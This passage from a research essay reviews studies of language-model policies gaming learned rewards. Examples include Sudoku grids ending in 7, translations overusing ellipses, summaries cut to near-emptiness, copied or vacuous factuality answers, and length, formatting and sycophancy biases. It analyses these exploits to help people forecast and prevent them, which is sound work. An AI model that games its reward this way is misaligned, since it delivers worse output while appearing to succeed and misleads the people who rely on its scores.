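Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues tested all three premises together in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) by training policies with reinforcement learning. In three of their experiments, the policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a Sudoku grid, written out row by row as 81 numbers, and had to complete it. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. Sudoku has exact rules, so the researchers could plant a flaw in the classifier's training data and then check how many of the policy's grids were really valid.

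| Flaw in the training data | Classifier's accuracy on held-out data | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of examples are invalid grids labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | About 85% of grids ended in 7, and under 15% were valid |
| Nearly all invalid examples repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | Most grids had no such repeat, but 92.8% of those were invalid |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% of grids were valid |

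In the first experiment, 500 of a million examples were mislabelled, and these were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier then accepted all 1,000 of the invalid, full-length grids ending in 7 that the researchers showed it. A policy trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly, so optimizing the reward caused the collapse, rather than the label errors themselves.

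Accuracy could not have exposed this flaw, because the held-out data contained the same kind of mislabelled grid, about 25 in 50,000, and accepting one counted as a correct answer. Counting numbers regardless of position would also have failed, because every valid grid contains nine 7s. An auditor who read 1,000 random examples would have had only a 39% chance of seeing a bad grid. But an auditor who thought to compare the last number of each example with its label would have found the flaw at once, since all 500 examples ending in 7 were labelled valid.

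A table would have exposed the second flaw by showing that a repeat in the last nine numbers almost perfectly separated invalid grids from valid ones. But an auditor might have approved of this feature, since a valid grid cannot have such a repeat. The data lacked invalid grids with a correct last row and an error elsewhere. A contrast set would have supplied them by swapping two numbers higher up in valid grids, and would have tested whether the score fell. The gap mattered because, in the policy's samples, grids without a repeat in the last nine numbers earned an average reward of 0.999 when valid and 0.983 when invalid, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from completing the puzzle correctly.

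No table of cues and labels would have revealed the third flaw. Every example in the data ended in 1, whether it was valid or not, so the ending was unrelated to the label. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers. An auditor who checked which endings the data covered would have noticed that the others were missing, but would have had to score invalid grids with those endings to learn whether the classifier accepted them.

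Pang and colleagues also found flaws that they had not planted. For Chinese-to-English translation, they trained a classifier on expert annotations to predict whether each word or punctuation mark was free of error, and rewarded the policy for each one separately. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. During the policy's training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. When they retrained the classifier and the policy, the exploit changed. One policy overused "conduct", as in "have been able to conduct the evidence", and another overused "in accordance with".

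Counting would have shown that experts rarely marked ellipses or the word "conduct" as errors. "Conduct" made up 0.01% of the data and was error-free about 95% of the time. But the exploits differed between runs even though the counts were the same, so much of the difference must come from which cues each classifier happened to learn and which outputs each policy happened to sample. An audit of the data alone could therefore identify candidate exploits but not predict which one a given run would find.

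Two other experiments resemble the third Sudoku case. In one, the policy had to write a summary that was faithful to every article in a group, and a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy provided the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two or fewer. An auditor could have found the minimum length in seconds, and could have guessed the exploit without any data, because a summary that states almost nothing can hardly be unfaithful.

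In the other, a German-to-English policy learned from BLEURT, an automatic metric trained on human ratings of translations. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long sentences became more repetitive. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. BLEURT gave the policy's highly repetitive translations an average of 42.7 and its less repetitive ones 42.3, so it failed to penalize repetition but barely rewarded it. The repetition probably came from the policy, since language models often repeat themselves in long outputs. An auditor who saw how rare repetition was in the data would have known that the metric was untested on it, but no cue in the data pointed towards repetition as the exploit.

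These experiments show that exploits can happen but do not measure how often. In the Sudoku runs, Pang and colleagues chose the KL weight that produced the highest reward from the classifier, which favours exploitation. In the BLEURT experiment, they found repetition even with a large KL weight, but they do not establish how readily policies exploit such flaws under other settings.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

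Researchers documented a natural cue in toxicity classifiers years before others observed its effect on language models. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic.

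To find such cues, Dixon and colleagues compiled 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments and "muslim" twice as common, but "atheist" was slightly less common. They also noticed that toxic comments tended to be short. An auditor could have predicted from these findings that a language model steered away from "toxic" text would avoid mentioning certain groups and would write longer text.

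The first forecast fits the results in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier's gradient to adjust the model's internal activations while it generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The disparity was similar for African-American English and grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English. It was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of GeDi, a method that combines GPT-2's predictions with those of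 a second language model.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Detoxifying the model made it worse at modeling texts about marginalized groups and texts in their dialects. The researchers identified each text's topic from Wikipedia's metadata rather than keywords, which suggests that the damage was not limited to sentences containing a few listed words.

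None of these methods was reinforcement learning. Xu, Pathak and colleagues used PPLM and GeDi, fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text, and tried an output filter that drew ten continuations and kept the least toxic. Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents from the training data, filtered up to four outputs per prompt, and also used PPLM. The two output filters come closest to the optimization at issue, since keeping the least toxic of ten outputs is best-of-n sampling. Crowd workers judged continuations from the ten-output filter, and from the other methods, to be worse on African-American English prompts than on White-Aligned ones. Both groups link the damage to bias in toxicity classification, but Xu, Pathak and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with a corrected classifier, which would have tested the explanation directly.

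Developers use toxicity classifiers as rewards for reinforcement learning, as in the detoxification experiment of *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. One version of its reward scores each sentence by how much it changes the toxicity of the text so far. If the classifier treated identity terms as toxic, a sentence that introduced one would receive the whole penalty, so the policy would quickly learn which sentence to avoid.

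Faal, Schmitt and Yu anticipated this problem in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). They trained their reward classifier to recognize mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as well as toxicity, hoping it would learn to tell the two apart, and then trained GPT-2 with PPO. On toxic prompts, the average score of the most toxic of 20 continuations fell from 0.64 to 0.17. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the policy was less toxic than every baseline. But the four baselines were GPT-2 itself and three methods that don't use reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show what PPO would have done with an ordinary toxicity classifier. Low toxicity is also a poor test for this exploit, because a policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a minority would score well.

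### Whether the cues were too easy to forecast

A sceptic could fairly object that the Sudoku experiments prove little about forecasting, because Pang and colleagues planted the grids ending in 7 and so knew to check for them. The experiments support the premise that optimization amplifies an easily produced, rewarded cue, even one found in only one example in 2,000, but they do not test whether an auditor could have picked that cue out from all the others.

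The natural cues partly answer the objection, because in two cases the cue was known first. Researchers had published lists of SNLI's artifacts a year before Wallace and colleagues' search put "nobody" at the top, and Dixon and colleagues described the bias against identity terms four years before the studies of detoxified models. But the SNLI result came from a search over words, and the toxicity results came from methods other than reinforcement learning. The ellipses did come from reinforcement learning on natural data, but Pang and colleagues do not report naming them or "conduct" before training.

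A fair test would also count the cues that policies ignored. In the translation data, experts marked at most five errors in each translation, so a large share of the vocabulary was probably error-free nearly all the time. A list that included "conduct", which was error-free 95% of the time, would have to include every other word with a rate at least that high. Without some way of ranking the candidates, an auditor could have had "conduct" on the list and still had no reason to expect a policy to exploit it rather than any of hundreds of other words. Pang and colleagues suggest studying how exploitation depends on a cue's simplicity and on the share of examples that contain it, which might shorten such a list.

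## A direct test: entailment classifiers as rewards for summaries

Summarization offers a fairer test. Researchers documented the cues in natural language inference data from 2018 onwards, and others, mostly some years later, used classifiers for the same task as rewards in reinforcement learning. The cues that serve as the forecast were therefore documented before the training, and nobody planted a flaw in the classifier.

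### What the cue studies predict

If the article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, each cue for entailment predicts how reinforcement learning will change summaries. The strongest cue is word overlap. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI labeled most hypotheses built from the premise's words as entailment, so a policy should take more of its words from the article. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tended to be short, so summaries should get shorter. Crowd workers wrote entailed hypotheses by generalizing and neutral ones by adding details, so summaries should become vaguer and less detailed. Negation was a cue for contradiction, so "no" and "nobody" should become rarer.

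Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* that automatic metrics for scoring summaries without a human-written reference may rely on word overlap and length.

### An entailment reward for news summaries

Roit and colleagues ran the main experiment, training on XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as its summary, and the policy sees only the rest. The opening sentence often contains facts that don't appear in the rest of the article, and earlier research had found that only about 20% of these summaries were entailed by the remaining text. A policy trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details, giving an entailment reward many errors to correct.

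The policy was T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on XSum. The training objective combined the reward with a KL penalty through a single weight α, where p is the classifier's probability of entailment:

(1 − α) × average of ln p − α × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Dividing by 1 − α gives the form used earlier, with β = α/(1 − α). The researchers tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, so β was 0.11 or 0.25. Because the reward is a logarithm, the optimal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by p^(1/β), which is p^9 under the weaker penalty and p^4 under the stronger one. If leaving out a place name raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the shorter version's probability relative to the longer one rises by a factor of about 470 under the weaker penalty and about 15 under the stronger one. A further cut that raises p from 0.99 to 1 adds a factor of only 1.1, even under the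 weaker penalty. The reward therefore strongly encourages dropping doubtful details but gives little incentive to keep cutting once p is close to 1.

Human raters also judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. They marked a summary as attributable if the article supported everything in it.

| | Before RL | RL, α = 0.2 | RL, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
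| Attributable, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Coverage (share of words found in the article) | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density (roughly, length of copied runs) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

The two trained policies also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, so the KL penalty doesn't account for the whole difference between the last two columns.

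### The forecast against the outcome

Coverage rose, as the overlap cue predicts, but the policy did not copy more words. Multiplying coverage by length gives about 15.0 copied words per summary before training and 13.3 after. Words absent from the article fell further, from about 6.7 to 4.4, so the share of copied words went up. Density stayed at about one word, below the 1.21 and 1.42 of two smaller models that other researchers had trained for faithfulness by different methods. Roit and colleagues, who had warned of copying beforehand, concluded that the policy had not resorted to copying and read the higher coverage as a sign of fewer invented details.

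The prediction that summaries would get shorter was more accurate. Length fell by 18% under the weaker penalty and by 7% under the stronger one. A policy with only 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the reference summaries, which the researchers describe as hacking the reward. The reward had little effect on summaries of Reddit posts, probably because the classifier already accepted 94% of those summaries before reinforcement learning began. Their length fell from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens.

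The evidence on vagueness comes from a manual check of 60 summaries produced under the stronger penalty. The classifier's label for each had changed between two checkpoints, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of the 60, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific description with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. SNLI's crowd workers did nearly the same thing when they replaced "dog" with "animal". The measures of copying and length don't cover negation, so the forecast about "no" and "nobody" remains untested.

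In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found the same drift with different reward classifiers. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies on XSum with entailment rewards. To test whether averaging reward classifiers prevents exploits, they used five classifiers pretrained with different random seeds, and trained one policy against each and a sixth against the average. All six policies quickly began writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers suspect that averaging helped little because every classifier rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less. Their policies trained on human preferences between summaries wrote longer ones, so the shortening is not a general effect of reinforcement learning on summaries.

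Both teams used classifiers trained on ANLI, not on the datasets in which the cues were first found. ANLI's creators asked writers for hypotheses that an existing classifier would get wrong, which should weaken simple cues such as word overlap, though it may introduce others. The closest match on training data is an earlier experiment in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018). Pasunuru and Bansal trained their classifier on SNLI and MultiNLI and used it to reward summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They multiplied the reward by the summary's length divided by the reference summary's, because very short sentences otherwise received misleadingly high scores. They thus identified the length exploit in the same year that Gururangan and colleagues published SNLI's length statistics.

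With that correction in place, the policy copied slightly less than before. The share of four-word sequences not found in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. This is only weak evidence against the copying forecast, because the premise was the reference summary instead of the article, so copying the article did not guarantee overlap with the premise. Optimization was also light, raising the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%.

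### Did the policy fool the classifier?

Short and vague summaries really are entailed more often, so a match between forecast and outcome does not show that the policy exploited a shortcut. If an article supports "two people were arrested in Leeds on Monday", it also supports "two people were arrested", but an article that supports the shorter sentence may not support the longer one. Shorter, vaguer and more closely copied summaries could have been predicted from the definition of entailment, without the cue studies.

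Unlike the definition, the cue studies predict that a policy exploiting lexical overlap would write false summaries using the article's own words, much as the false hypotheses in HANS reuse words from their premises. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries, out of 100 from the policy trained with the weaker penalty, that most raters found unsupported. In 28 of them, the policy had added a name, number, place or role that was not in the article, and only five contradicted the article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The classifier accepted most of the 28, possibly because it relied on information from outside the article. These errors add new words and details, which is the opposite of what the overlap cue predicts.

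Most of the gap between the classifier's 94.7% and the raters' 56.6% existed before reinforcement learning, so it is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. If we assume for simplicity that the classifier accepted every summary the raters found attributable, the percentages divide each hundred summaries as follows.

| Per 100 summaries | Before RL | RL, α = 0.2 | RL, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
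| Supported and accepted | 27 | 39 | 57 |
| Unsupported but accepted | 37 | 44 | 38 |
| Unsupported and rejected | 36 | 17 | 5 |

The net change under the weaker penalty went almost entirely into supported summaries. If the policy had mainly learned to fool the classifier, the middle row would have grown at the expense of the bottom one. The assumption matters little here, because the middle figure in the last column would be 43 even if the classifier had rejected only supported summaries after training. The human percentages have a margin of error of about five points, so the rise to 44 under the stronger penalty may mean little. Raters were also told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, which accounts for some of the middle row in every column.

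The table does show a different problem. The classifier rejected about half of the unsupported summaries before the policy was trained, but only about one in eight afterwards. Training had removed the errors that the classifier could detect and left those it could not, so the same classifier became much worse at detecting errors without the policy learning any new way to fool it.

Cutting details at random would not explain the improvement either. If every detail is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and the number of details is proportional to length, cutting 18% of the details would raise the share of attributable summaries from 27.3% to 0.273^0.82, or about 35%. Raters judged 56.6% of the summaries attributable, which suggests that the large policy mostly removed or corrected the details that were wrong. They also judged its summaries more likely to contain the important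 information. Most of the large policy's change therefore looks like a legitimate way to increase the reward. The small policy that halved the length of its summaries is more likely to have truly exploited the reward.

### Factuality rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent rewards check longer answers, often one sentence or one claim at a time, and the policies trained on them have exploited their rewards more than those trained on XSum. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer questions using a few retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages. The table shows results for policies trained without a KL penalty on ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that call for long answers.

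| | Qwen3.5-9B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 99.8 |
| Share of words in copied runs of five or more | 38.8% | 72.8% | 45.5% | 4.6% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 24 | 8 |
| Correct short answers included | 45.5% | 27.6% | 35.2% | 0.5% |

Both policies earned an almost perfect reward while their answers got much worse. They did this in different ways, both of which the cue studies suggest. The Qwen policy copied more and more, until 81% of its answers contained only copied sentences. The Llama policy almost stopped copying and wrote sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the checker could accept based on the question alone.

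Best-of-n sampling before training would have correctly predicted what only one of the two policies learned to exploit. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers raised the share of copied words for every model that Pham and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor who relied on this result would have predicted copying for both policies and been wrong about Llama. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently, but in these runs knowing the three cues was not enough to predict which one a given policy would exploit.

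Here, too, the cue is informative. Among 131,087 sentences from another dataset, human annotators found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences that models had written themselves, so the checker is right to score copied sentences higher. The exploit arises because the reward is as high for quoting a passage as for answering the question.

Attempts to block copying changed the exploit. With a KL weight of 0.04, the Qwen policy copied no more than before, but declined to answer 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1%, and wrote shorter answers. With a penalty on copied words, it cut copying to 11.8% and declined 64.5% of questions.

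Policies have also found an exploit that was not in the forecast. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for the accuracy of its claims when it answered without source text. Their system split each answer into claims, checked them against web search results and computed F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported by the search results. The researchers warn that rewarding accuracy alone can make a policy write much shorter answers. In their test, however, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The formula may explain why, since an answer with one supported claim and no others scores only 1/2, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41, or 0.73.

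A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, and some of their facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail raised supported claims to 38.3 but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. In an early experiment, a policy asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that little information was available, then recited correct facts about immigration law. A developer could not have predicted this exploit from inference datasets, which contain no question for the hypothesis to answer, but could have predicted it by noticing that the formula has no term for relevance.

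A stricter reward produced a result closer to that of the large XSum policy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of one if it contradicted none of the retrieved documents and zero otherwise. After training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the roughly 16 claims it dropped were false. An auditor who looked only at length would have mistaken this for an exploit. The result depended on the settings, however. In a separate comparison with a weaker KL penalty, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers.

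### An experiment to separate a shortcut from a sound strategy

Counting correct claims before and after training, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did, distinguishes selective omission from brevity, but it does not show whether the reward classifier penalized true details. A researcher could test this by taking details that a policy dropped during training, checking by hand which ones the article supports, and putting those back into the summary. If the classifier's score falls when a supported detail returns, the classifier is rewarding vagueness itself. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a related test, which checks whether adding a phrase such as "the document discusses" changes a summary's score, since a phrase with no factual content cannot raise the score by making the summary better supported.

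The decisive experiment would correct the classifier's reliance on word overlap and repeat the training. A researcher would write false summaries using the article's own words and true summaries using different words, then train the classifier on them until it classified both kinds equally accurately. McCoy and colleagues' retraining of BERT suggests that this is feasible, but their results on new sentence types were uneven, so the correction may be incomplete. The researcher would then train two policies from the same starting point and with the same KL penalty, one on the original classifier and one on the corrected one, and ask people to judge both sets of summaries. If coverage rose equally under both, the original classifier's reliance on overlap could not explain the rise. If it rose less under the corrected classifier, and people found those summaries at least as well supported, the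 difference would measure the shortcut's contribution.

In a related experiment, Pham and colleagues changed how the reward used the checker but did not correct the checker itself. Their revised reward credited only sentences that the policy had written itself, that said more than the question and that the passages supported. It also compared individual sentences during training instead of whole answers. Across four models and five datasets, the policies copied less than before training and wrote more supported sentences of their own. For one of the Llama models, human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. Better support therefore did not require more copying, even though copied sentences are more reliable on average.

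## The view that a cue gives the direction but not the size

Entailment rewards made XSum summaries shorter, as the cue studies predicted, but how much shorter depended on the policy and the KL penalty. On the cautious view, this is typical, and a developer needs more information than the cue to forecast how much a feature will change.

### How a bonus becomes a frequency

The formula for the optimal policy shows what that other information is. Suppose a reward classifier adds a bonus b to every response that has some yes/no feature, such as a heading, and that responses with and without the feature are otherwise alike. Since the optimum multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by e^(r/β), responses with the feature gain an extra factor of e^(b/β). Rescaling the probabilities changes both groups by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the odds, which are the share of responses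 with the feature divided by the share without it:

new odds = old odds × e^(b/β)

With b/β = 5, the odds are multiplied by about 148. A feature that starts in 1% of outputs goes from odds of 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, or 60% of outputs. With the same bonus, a feature that starts in 0.01% of outputs reaches only about 1.5%.

| Starting share | b/β = 2.5 | b/β = 5 | b/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.5% | 69% |
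| 1% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Halving β moves a developer one column to the right without any change to the classifier. The size of an exploit thus depends on the trained classifier's bonus for the cue, the penalty β set in the training recipe, and the cue's starting frequency in the policy. A table of words and labels measures none of these directly, because it describes texts that people wrote or judged.

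Other things are seldom equal, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. It replaces the factor e^(b/β) with the average of e^(r/β) among the starting policy's agreeing responses, divided by the same average among its correcting responses. The change in the share of agreeing responses is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. If the starting policy states the facts whatever the user believes, p is near zero and optimization has little to amplify.

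The general case also shows that average rewards reliably predict the direction only when optimization is weak. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, unusually persuasive, scores 2, while every correction scores 0.5. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.2 against 0.5. Weak optimization (β = 2) lowers the odds of agreement by about 9%, but with stronger optimization (β = 0.25), the rare high scorers raise the odds about fortyfold.

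For weak optimization Shapira and colleagues derive a simpler rule, which also covers features that come in degrees, such as length. The change in a feature's average is roughly its covariance with the reward under the starting policy, divided by β. Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, the rule for length becomes:

change in average length ≈ correlation × (spread of lengths) × (spread of rewards) / β

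If the correlation between length and reward is 0.7, the standard deviation is 40 tokens for length and 0.5 for reward, and β is 0.1, answers grow by about 140 tokens. If the standard deviation of reward were half as large and the correlation were the same, answers would grow by about 70 tokens. In experiments with several models, datasets and ways of injecting bias, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses predicted the direction in which sycophancy drifted.

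### Length in three preference datasets

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison of a cue in the data with its effect after training, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward classifiers on three datasets, then trained a policy against each classifier with PPO, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models throughout. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

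Answers got longer in all three settings. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the trained policy with the starting policy inside each bucket. Any gain within a bucket had to come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
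| Reward classifier's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

WebGPT had the weakest length cue in the data but produced the strongest exploit, and its answers more than doubled in length. An auditor with only the first row would have worried least about WebGPT and most about RLCD. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a classifier that used only length would give the longer answer an advantage of 0.23 on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD.

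With only three datasets, any particular ordering would come up by chance one time in six. Stack's starting answers were also close to the limit of about 256 tokens, so that policy had little room to earn reward by writing more, and its 47% probably understates how strongly the classifier rewards length. Without Stack, the comparison rests on two datasets. The 98% for WebGPT is also unreliable, because the trained policy wrote so much more than the starting policy that few of their answers fell in the same length bucket. The researchers therefore trained further policies with a KL weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04. Length then accounted for about 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 81% on RLCD and 44% on Stack, which keeps the order but puts WebGPT only slightly ahead of RLCD.

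Tripling the penalty had very different effects on length itself. On WebGPT, answers grew to 120 tokens instead of 230, but on RLCD, where the change made no visible difference, they grew to 97 instead of 94. The classifiers were the same in both cases, and no one could have forecast either result from the preference data.

Some of the added length may have been worth having. Singhal and colleagues replaced the classifier with a reward for approaching a target length and nothing else. A panel of language-model judges, standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting policies to the starting ones about as often as it preferred the policies trained on learned rewards:

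| Share of comparisons won against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The last row suggests that the judges don't simply like long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than what the length-trained policy wrote, but it won less often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the starting policy, so a policy trained to write longer answers incurs a smaller penalty if it adds description instead.

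One of the paper's examples, from the policy trained on the learned WebGPT reward, shows that the result can be mixed. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting policy answered paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then added several more sentences, one of which wrongly attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals.

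### Why the weaker cue had more effect

One likely reason is that the weight a classifier gives to one cue depends on which other cues it has learned, so a modest cue can dominate the score when the classifier has learned little else. On RLCD the full classifier beat the longer-answer rule by 17 percentage points, so it had learned much more than length. On WebGPT it beat the rule by only six points, which suggests it had learned less besides length.

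Singhal and colleagues found a second reason by following individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For each pair they averaged the classifier's confidence, meaning the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the classifier never learned much from them. Among the rest, confidence closely tracked the length rule. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the classifier was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. The classifier seems to have learned to reward length from a small set of "easy" pairs, and the pattern was clearest in WebGPT. The 55.7% is an average over all the pairs, including the many that had little influence on the classifier.

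If the count in the data determined the bonus, removing the imbalance should remove the bonus. The researchers tested this by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost.

| After balancing | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward classifier's accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
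| Average tokens after PPO | not reported | 148 | 82 |

Balancing worked on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and the judges preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward, along with nearly everything else the classifier had learned. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer helped to predict the label, and the policy still lengthened its answers from 59 tokens to 82. Someone checking the balanced RLCD data would have found that longer and shorter answers won equally often, and might have concluded that the data had no length bias.

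### How much biased data it takes

Singhal and colleagues compared datasets that differed in many ways at once, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, varied the strength of a cue and held the rest of the data fixed. They removed responses with bold text or lists, which left 71,600 preference pairs. They then added small numbers of pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted response as better. They tested each retrained classifier on 200 new pairs of the same kind and counted how often it scored the formatted response higher. A classifier unaffected by formatting would do so half the time.

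| Biased pairs added | Formatted version wins: bold | Formatted version wins: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | | 79.5% |

A hundred pairs were enough to give the classifier a clear preference for lists. That fits the Sudoku experiment, in which flawed labels on 0.05% of the examples ruined the policy. But at equal doses the two cues had different effects, with lists having the larger effect at 0.14% and bold text at 0.70%. With only 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3.5 points, so the small differences may be noise, but the contrast between the two curves is too large to dismiss. A developer who knew the exact number of biased pairs could still have misjudged which cue the classifier favoured more.

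Counts predict better in one natural dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined. This result is their study's best evidence for the optimistic view. FsfairX is a reward classifier trained on a cleaned collection of 700,000 preference pairs. For each feature, the table shows how common it was in that collection's preferred and rejected responses, and how often FsfairX favoured a response with the feature over the same response without it.

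| Feature | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Ratio | FsfairX favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 1.39 | 68.5% |
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 1.14 | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 1.08 | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 0.97 | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 0.80 | 15% |

The ratio correctly predicts the direction for all six features, and their order except for the near-tie at the top, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect. Lists and bold text have almost the same ratio, but FsfairX favoured bold text nearly every time and lists about two times in three. Exclamation marks were almost neutral in the data, yet the classifier penalised them in most pairs.

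The success did not carry over to the other model whose training data they could examine. Zephyr was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate classifier. The policy's probabilities still imply a reward for any response. Lists were more common among the preferred responses in Zephyr's data (34.5% against 27.9%), but its implied reward did not favour or penalise them. Exclamation marks were slightly less common among the preferred responses, yet the implied reward favoured them 72% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a second case like FsfairX would be, because implied rewards may behave differently from trained classifiers, but it shows that even the predicted direction can be wrong.

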